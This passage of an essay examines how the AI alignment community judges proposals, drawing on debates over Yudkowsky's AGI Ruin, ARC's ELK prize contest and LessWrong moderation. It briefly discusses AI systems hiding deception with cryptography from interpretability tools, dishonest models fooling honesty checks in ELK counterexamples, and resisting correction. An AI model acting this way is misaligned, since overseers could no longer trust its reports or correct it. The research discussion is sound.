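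In the comments under *AGI Ruin*, Evan Hubinger (2022), another alignment researcher, called the complaint in point 41 ridiculously unfair. He argued that anyone who writes an overview has to choose what to include, so nobody else would have produced the same list. He was confident that he, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already published every core technical idea in it. He went through points 1 to 36, naming earlier work for most of them and dismissing a few as answers to particular bad plans. He then checked three randomly chosen matches in detail.

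| Point | What *AGI Ruin* claims | What Hubinger found in earlier work | A commenter's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Some problems first appear only when an AI really could overpower its makers | A deceptive AI may watch for good opportunities to defect | Very similar, though the earlier version is a special case |
| 15 | Fast gains in ability may break many safety assumptions at once | AI may go quickly from human level to far beyond it | Leaves out the link to alignment, but not worth much argument |
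| 32 | An AI can't imitate human text powerfully without dangerous thinking of its own | Imitating human language may be enough for some demanding tasks | Well off the mark |

The commenter seems right about point 32, because the earlier passage is about whether imitation would be good enough to compete, not whether it would be safe. The three draws therefore give one good match, one partial match and one miss. Three draws are too few to judge the whole list, but they make "every core technical idea" look like an overstatement. They also make it hard to believe that only Yudkowsky saw these problems.

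One of Yudkowsky's defenders agreed that the list contained little unpublished material, but took the real complaint to be that nobody else was discovering new items for it. As this defender remembered it, even Hubinger's best-known paper, on AI systems that develop their own goals during training, was a response to prompting. The defender also thought the "null string" claim didn't fit Yudkowsky's own account of his intellectual history. Yudkowsky then revised the claim to a nearly empty string of unusual social inputs, and named several writers, including Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge, who had shown him that the subject was important.

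Yudkowsky also invited Hubinger to name difficulties missing from the list, and Hubinger gave five off the top of his head. One was that a tool for reading a model's internals can't reliably show that the model is safe unless the user also knows how it was trained, because the model might have hidden its deception with cryptography. The general question of whether a tool could detect such encryption was precise enough that one reader raised an objection and refuted it alone. The reader first objected that a good enough tool could surely find the encryption, but then imagined an AI that runs a supposedly perfect detector on itself and uses encryption only if the detector reports none. The detector would be wrong whatever it reported, so no detector can work in every case.

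Yudkowsky encouraged Hubinger to turn the five difficulties into a longer post, but said that he had been trying to list more central ones. A commenter replied that people probably disagree about which difficulties are central, and nobody in the exchange settled the question. Judging what matters most is arguably a large part of understanding a field, and a list of breaks is poor evidence of that judgment unless people already agree on what matters.

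*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the views of eight members of the team. They broadly agreed with several of Yudkowsky's technical claims, including that no reliable signal shows whether an AI's output is aligned, and that a goal-driven AI's reasoning runs against letting people correct it. But most of them rejected point 39, because they didn't think researchers need to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress. They were divided on points 41 and 43. Their responses show that working researchers can agree with Yudkowsky about many of the flaws without accepting his test of who counts as a researcher, though eight people at one company aren't a survey of the field.

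Christiano would prefer to test understanding through predictions. He doesn't think Yudkowsky has a record of showing understanding in other ways, such as building things or making good everyday predictions. Christiano says that if twenty years of evidence really support Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to predict better than people who don't share them. Predictions would also test whether the critic knows what will go right, which a list of flaws can't.

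### The list after four years

lc, who had argued for proofs of concept in 2023, went back over *AGI Ruin* in April 2026 and compared it with what AI had become. lc isn't an alignment researcher and mostly left the points about other researchers alone. On the technical points, lc still agreed with most of the list but came away less impressed by its author. The years had been kinder to Christiano, who had expected developers to train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects. One commenter thought the gap between the two men's predictions wasn't huge, and that Christiano had made mistakes of his own.

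lc's main complaint was that phrases like "sufficiently powerful" carry most of the argument. Whether a particular proposal works may depend on when a model starts trying to influence its own training, or on how far red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and tools for reading its internals can raise the level that developers can safely reach. Yudkowsky points to the hazards without answering such questions. lc thought that would be fine for someone who said AI might be risky, but not for someone so pessimistic about every technical approach.

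A commenter answered that few concrete proposals for aligning superintelligent systems are free of known catastrophic flaws. The commenter thought Anthropic's plan was to apply every method it had and hope that this would be enough once a model could start improving AI by itself. The commenter added that the company's checks depended on its models being too weak to hide their misalignment, which was becoming less safe to assume. lc hadn't read the company documents behind this claim but thought it very possible. The two still disagreed about whether developers can get enough useful work out of AI to repair these flaws before a model is capable enough to exploit them.

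## Does the norm discourage new proposers?

Newcomers haven't broken anything yet, so a field that asks for a record of breaks could lose people whose ideas it needs. Yudkowsky wrote separate advice for beginners in Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a companion to the page on breaking things. It addresses people who arrive with one idea they think solves all of alignment, such as a simple goal for the AI, a guideline for every developer, or a large diagram of connected boxes.

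Yudkowsky suggests that new proposers first read about why other people find the problem hard and how earlier proposals failed. Then they could pick one subproblem and find out something new about it. Someone with a broad approach could show exactly how it handles one subproblem. He wants a contribution so crisp that, if it's wrong, somebody can "shoot it down today" instead of waiting 20 years to see what happens. Or new proposers could break a proposal already under discussion, since a critic who assumes it is broken or incomplete is probably right.

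Yudkowsky's other reason is fatigue. He says everyone in the field has already heard a dozen terrible total solutions, and probably nothing fun came of discussing them. Researchers who ignore a newcomer aren't necessarily hostile to outsiders, since people in most fields rarely make time for someone who shows no awareness of the usual obstacles. He also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's observation that people find better solutions if they discuss a problem thoroughly before discussing answers, but seem less likely to do so when the problem is hard. Yudkowsky applies this to building a friendly machine intelligence, joking that it must be very hard because so many people propose a solution in the first 15 seconds.

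### Condescension

Around June 2016, a commenter objected at length to the companion page. Most of the objections also apply to *Show me what you've broken*.

The commenter shared the worry that newcomers would ignore earlier work, including MIRI's, but thought the page, like MIRI's communication in general, risked seeming condescending. It might suit a random person discussing alignment on LessWrong, but it didn't suit a machine-learning researcher new to the subject, even one with mistaken ideas. Some of these researchers had far more academic standing than almost anyone working on alignment. The commenter added that mainstream researchers knew a lot more than MIRI about how to do good research, and that each side was ignoring the other partly because it was being ignored itself.

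Yudkowsky agreed that the page was "problematic" and said that his colleague Rob Bensinger should probably rewrite it. He made a couple of edits himself, to aim it more clearly at cranks and remove some of the language the commenter had singled out. But he pointed out that several prestigious people also claim to solve alignment in 15 seconds, and asked what the commenter would do about them. The commenter didn't address the question in their next message.

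This objection is the easiest to answer, because Yudkowsky could give the same advice politely. The phrase "show me what you've broken" is harder to soften, and most beginners are only asking for a hearing, not claiming that their system is secure. Nobody in the exchange named a researcher whom the page had driven away, so the exchange shows only that the risk is plausible.

### Whose subproblems?

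The commenter also complained that the advice assumes MIRI's own division of the problem. The commenter found two other approaches plausible. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want from what they do. The other was "act-based agents", which try to take the actions their overseers would want. Both approaches have parts, but these don't match MIRI's list of subproblems, so to MIRI they would look like attempts to solve everything at once.

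To show how this feels, the commenter reversed the situation and imagined a community that thinks of AI safety as a list of things a robot might do, such as injuring people, offending them or stealing. A visitor tells the community that it needs a better theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved or refuted. When its members look puzzled, the visitor lays out a long agenda. They reply that it sounds very elaborate and suggest starting with a subproblem, like stopping robots from injuring people. The commenter admitted that the comparison was unfair, but MIRI did work on logical uncertainty, and this community would consider it the crank.

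Yudkowsky replied that MIRI's agenda wasn't meant to be a complete solution. He worried that act-based agents were supposed to solve too much with too simple an idea, but he had no complaint about how their supporters presented them. He said the supporters hadn't thought of the idea in 15 seconds or kept it too vague to criticise, and he thought it was fine to build a lasting structure and defend it in detail. This concession allows a broad approach that doesn't fit MIRI's categories, but it helps established researchers more than beginners because a detailed defence takes time and needs readers.

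The commenter then asked what a newcomer was supposed to break. They said MIRI's existing results seemed only loosely related to safety, and inverse reinforcement learning had so many open questions that a critic could do little more than list its obvious limitations. Yudkowsky offered just one example, utility indifference, "to not leave you completely dangling here". It's a good exercise, because a newcomer can derive the flaw from the formula. But Yudkowsky and his co-authors had already published that flaw, so a beginner could more easily learn from finding it than use it to build a record.

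Yudkowsky recommends both breaking proposals and choosing a subproblem. Breaking a proposal depends less on MIRI's framework, because a critic can accept the proposer's own terms and show that the scheme fails by them. The framework still matters when the field decides which proposals deserve an attack and which breaks deserve credit. In the commenter's view, Arbital's format made this worse because it presented pages as a consensus, without their authors' names, so an annoyed reader could only be annoyed at Arbital. Yudkowsky apologised and said that for the time being the site could only host different people's pages and link politely between opposing views.

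### When to start breaking things

A commenter on the longer page, "AI safety mindset", raised an objection about timing. The commenter, who described the disagreement with MIRI as relatively mild, planned to be fairly unconservative at first and to shift towards the security mindset once people understood which approaches to controlling AI might work. The commenter guessed that this would also have been right in the early days of cryptography, when the first job was to find the ideas that made secure communication practical.

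The commenter was also looking for flaws, although this sounds like a case for proposing first and breaking proposals later. They wanted to address deal-breakers, such as relying on AI to develop in one unlikely way, before the subtler failures that interested MIRI.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher has 100 days, sketching an idea takes 5, and attacking it thoroughly takes 20. A researcher who thoroughly attacks every idea gets through four. If a one-day check for deal-breakers eliminates eight ideas out of ten, the researcher can sketch and check ten ideas in 60 days and spend the other 40 attacking the two that survive. Checking first for common flaws that are quick to find lets the researcher consider more than twice as many ideas. The advantage disappears if the quick check rarely eliminates anything.

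Nobody in the thread replies to this objection, but the main text on Arbital contains the start of a reply. Yudkowsky wants researchers to ask what an idea would actually do and what in it is still useful, and so build up a library of ideas whose consequences they understand. A break that adds to this library needn't end work on the idea. Waiting to look for subtle flaws can also do harm if developers settle on an approach first. The commenter thought that most arguments for giving those flaws priority relied on implausible claims about future AI progress, especially a very fast takeoff. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much time there will be.

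### A contest with its own breakers

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center tried having outsiders do most of the proposing and its own researchers do most of the breaking. It had recently published its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI to tell people what it knows. The center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample the center had described so far. A flawed strategy could still win if the researchers had to describe a new kind of case to show how it would fail.

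Entrants therefore needed to know the existing breaks, but they didn't need to have made any themselves. The center offered up to $50,000 for ideas it hadn't considered, if they looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. It was also willing to pay for new counterexamples, in effect a small bounty for breakers. An entrant could describe a vague idea and then show why that whole category of solutions fails. When several people sent in similar ideas, the center could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to address. It invited questions, however "dumb", and offered brief verdicts on rough outlines when it had time. It said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

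One idea shows how the entries were graded. Some entrants proposed rewarding AIs whose answers vary more. Their reasoning was that two scenes can have identical camera footage even if a diamond is safe in one and thieves have hacked the camera and taken it in the other. An honest AI gives different answers about the two scenes, while an AI that predicts what a human would believe gives the same answer. But a dishonest AI can also vary its answers, by using its knowledge of the scene as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that a human would find consistent with the footage. The center had already listed this trick, so the best entries of this kind got only honourable mentions.

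Sam Marks won a prize with an idea that was harder to break. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room, and does it faster on each attempt, in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames and the footage looks normal. An honest AI's answers hardly change between attempts, but an AI that predicts human beliefs suddenly switches from saying the diamond is gone to saying it's there. Developers could therefore penalise an AI whose answers jump when its internal picture of the world has barely changed. The counterexample is an AI that stores its picture as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence very little but reverses its meaning, so the honest answers jump too.

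The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Even early entrants had a fair chance, since 8 of the 25 people in the first round won something, according to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Most proposals explored approaches that the center had already considered, which fits Yudkowsky's point about experts who are already familiar with the ideas proposed to them. But the number and quality of the entries surprised the organisers, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. They warned that missing a prize was not a consistent sign of a bad proposal, and admitted that their standards were slightly inconsistent.

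An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to LessWrong. The two contests differed too much for a close comparison, but a demanding standard clearly didn't keep people away in 2022. We can't tell from the number of entries how many people read the list of counterexamples and gave up. One person sent in two rough ideas, which the center thought existing counterexamples already covered. That person didn't give up, and posted the ideas under *Prizes for ELK proposals* on LessWrong to ask for an explanation.

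The contest also gave newcomers something to study, because its results describe the main families of proposals, covering about 90% of the entries, and the counterexamples that break them. The 2016 commenter had asked for proposals that a beginner could usefully attack, and these results are a much better answer than utility indifference alone. But somebody had to read all 197 proposals, and the organisers' time had already been a bottleneck for the earlier prize.

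### First posts on LessWrong

Most newcomers encounter the field's standards without entering a contest. Since about April 2023, LessWrong has told people writing a first post that the post is "a bit like an application" to a university. The moderators ask for a clear main point, sound reasoning and an answer to existing counterarguments, and they hold posts about AI to a particularly high standard. They judge the post and don't ask what the writer has broken, which is closer to the companion page's advice than to Yudkowsky's test for experts.

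One commenter said the message would have made them, as a new user, delay their first post for too long or throw away several ideas until they were nearly sure of one. Another asked whether that wasn't the intention, and compared it to an orchestra holding auditions. Raemon, a moderator, worried that the people most likely to take the message to heart might also be the most likely to write good posts. After a week, the message had not obviously reduced the number of people submitting. But a week is short, and the number could stay about the same even if the message deterred careful people more than careless ones.

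At that time, the moderators were already rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from newish users met their standard. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes a public list of rejected posts and comments, where anyone can look for good ones the moderators wrongly rejected. In a standard rejection notice, LessWrong tells people with AI proposals to try again with something short, built around their strongest argument, and admits that the moderators can't review every submission thoroughly.

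Chatbots made this harder. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, posted in July 2025, is for people who believe that they and a chatbot have discovered a new framework for alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion". In some cases the chatbot had recommended posting the framework on LessWrong. The post warns that a chatbot picks up what its user hopes to hear, and that asking it to be brutally honest only makes it attack everything.

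This is a worse version of the amateur cipher designer's problem, because people learn nothing from a reviewer who gives the same verdict on good and bad ideas. The post advises people to write the idea up without assistance, shorten it to a few sentences and show it to other humans. It also encourages people whose posts were rejected to try again. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a companion piece from September 2025, tells people to check their idea even if they feel confident, because most new scientific ideas turn out to be wrong.

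The warning about flattery still makes sense. But the July post's claim that AI is ill suited to judging ideas no longer holds, at least for well-defined problems, as Claude's attack on HAWK showed a year later. Instead of asking an AI whether an idea is good, a beginner can now ask it for a specific flaw, then check whether the flaw is real.

LessWrong's rules let a newcomer use AI to find a break, as long as they write it up themselves. In 2025, LessWrong required established users to add significant value to AI-written text and vouch for all of it, and it barred first-time writers from using any. The 2026 policy lets authors include AI text in labelled blocks, but a new user's post will probably still be rejected if it consists mostly of such blocks. Software rejects posts that seem to contain too much unlabelled AI text, and this now applies to established users too. Facts and arguments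 that a person found with an AI's help don't need a label if the person wrote the text.

The moderators' main reason is that readers want to know what the author believes. If someone asks why an author is so confident of a claim, it's a poor answer to say that an AI wrote the sentence and the author is less sure. One commenter added that writing something yourself is proof of work, and that AI largely removes that proof. A record of breaks partly serves a similar purpose for an unknown cryptographer, by showing that they have put in effort before asking others to do so.

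Neel Nanda, an established user, objected that the policy treats very different amounts of human work alike. He dictates drafts, has an AI edit them and then edits the result, and by his reading he would have had to label several of his popular posts as AI-written. The moderators answered that those posts were fine and that their detector wouldn't have flagged them. They also said that many people, including some respected users, misjudge whether they can stand behind AI-edited text. Nanda could get a ruling by asking in the comments, but an unknown author with the same habits would be more likely to have their post checked by the detector first.

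LessWrong's rules for AI agents are stricter, because an agent normally needs a human who works on the post and vouches for it. The one exception is an agent with little-known information and good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. Such an agent may post alone, without having broken anything first.

Stricter rules haven't made proposals easy to sort. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon reported "more sophisticated LLM-slop" in the moderation queue in 2026 than eight months earlier. As bad proposals become better written, moderators can tell less from the prose and have to examine more of the arguments, which takes time they were already short of.
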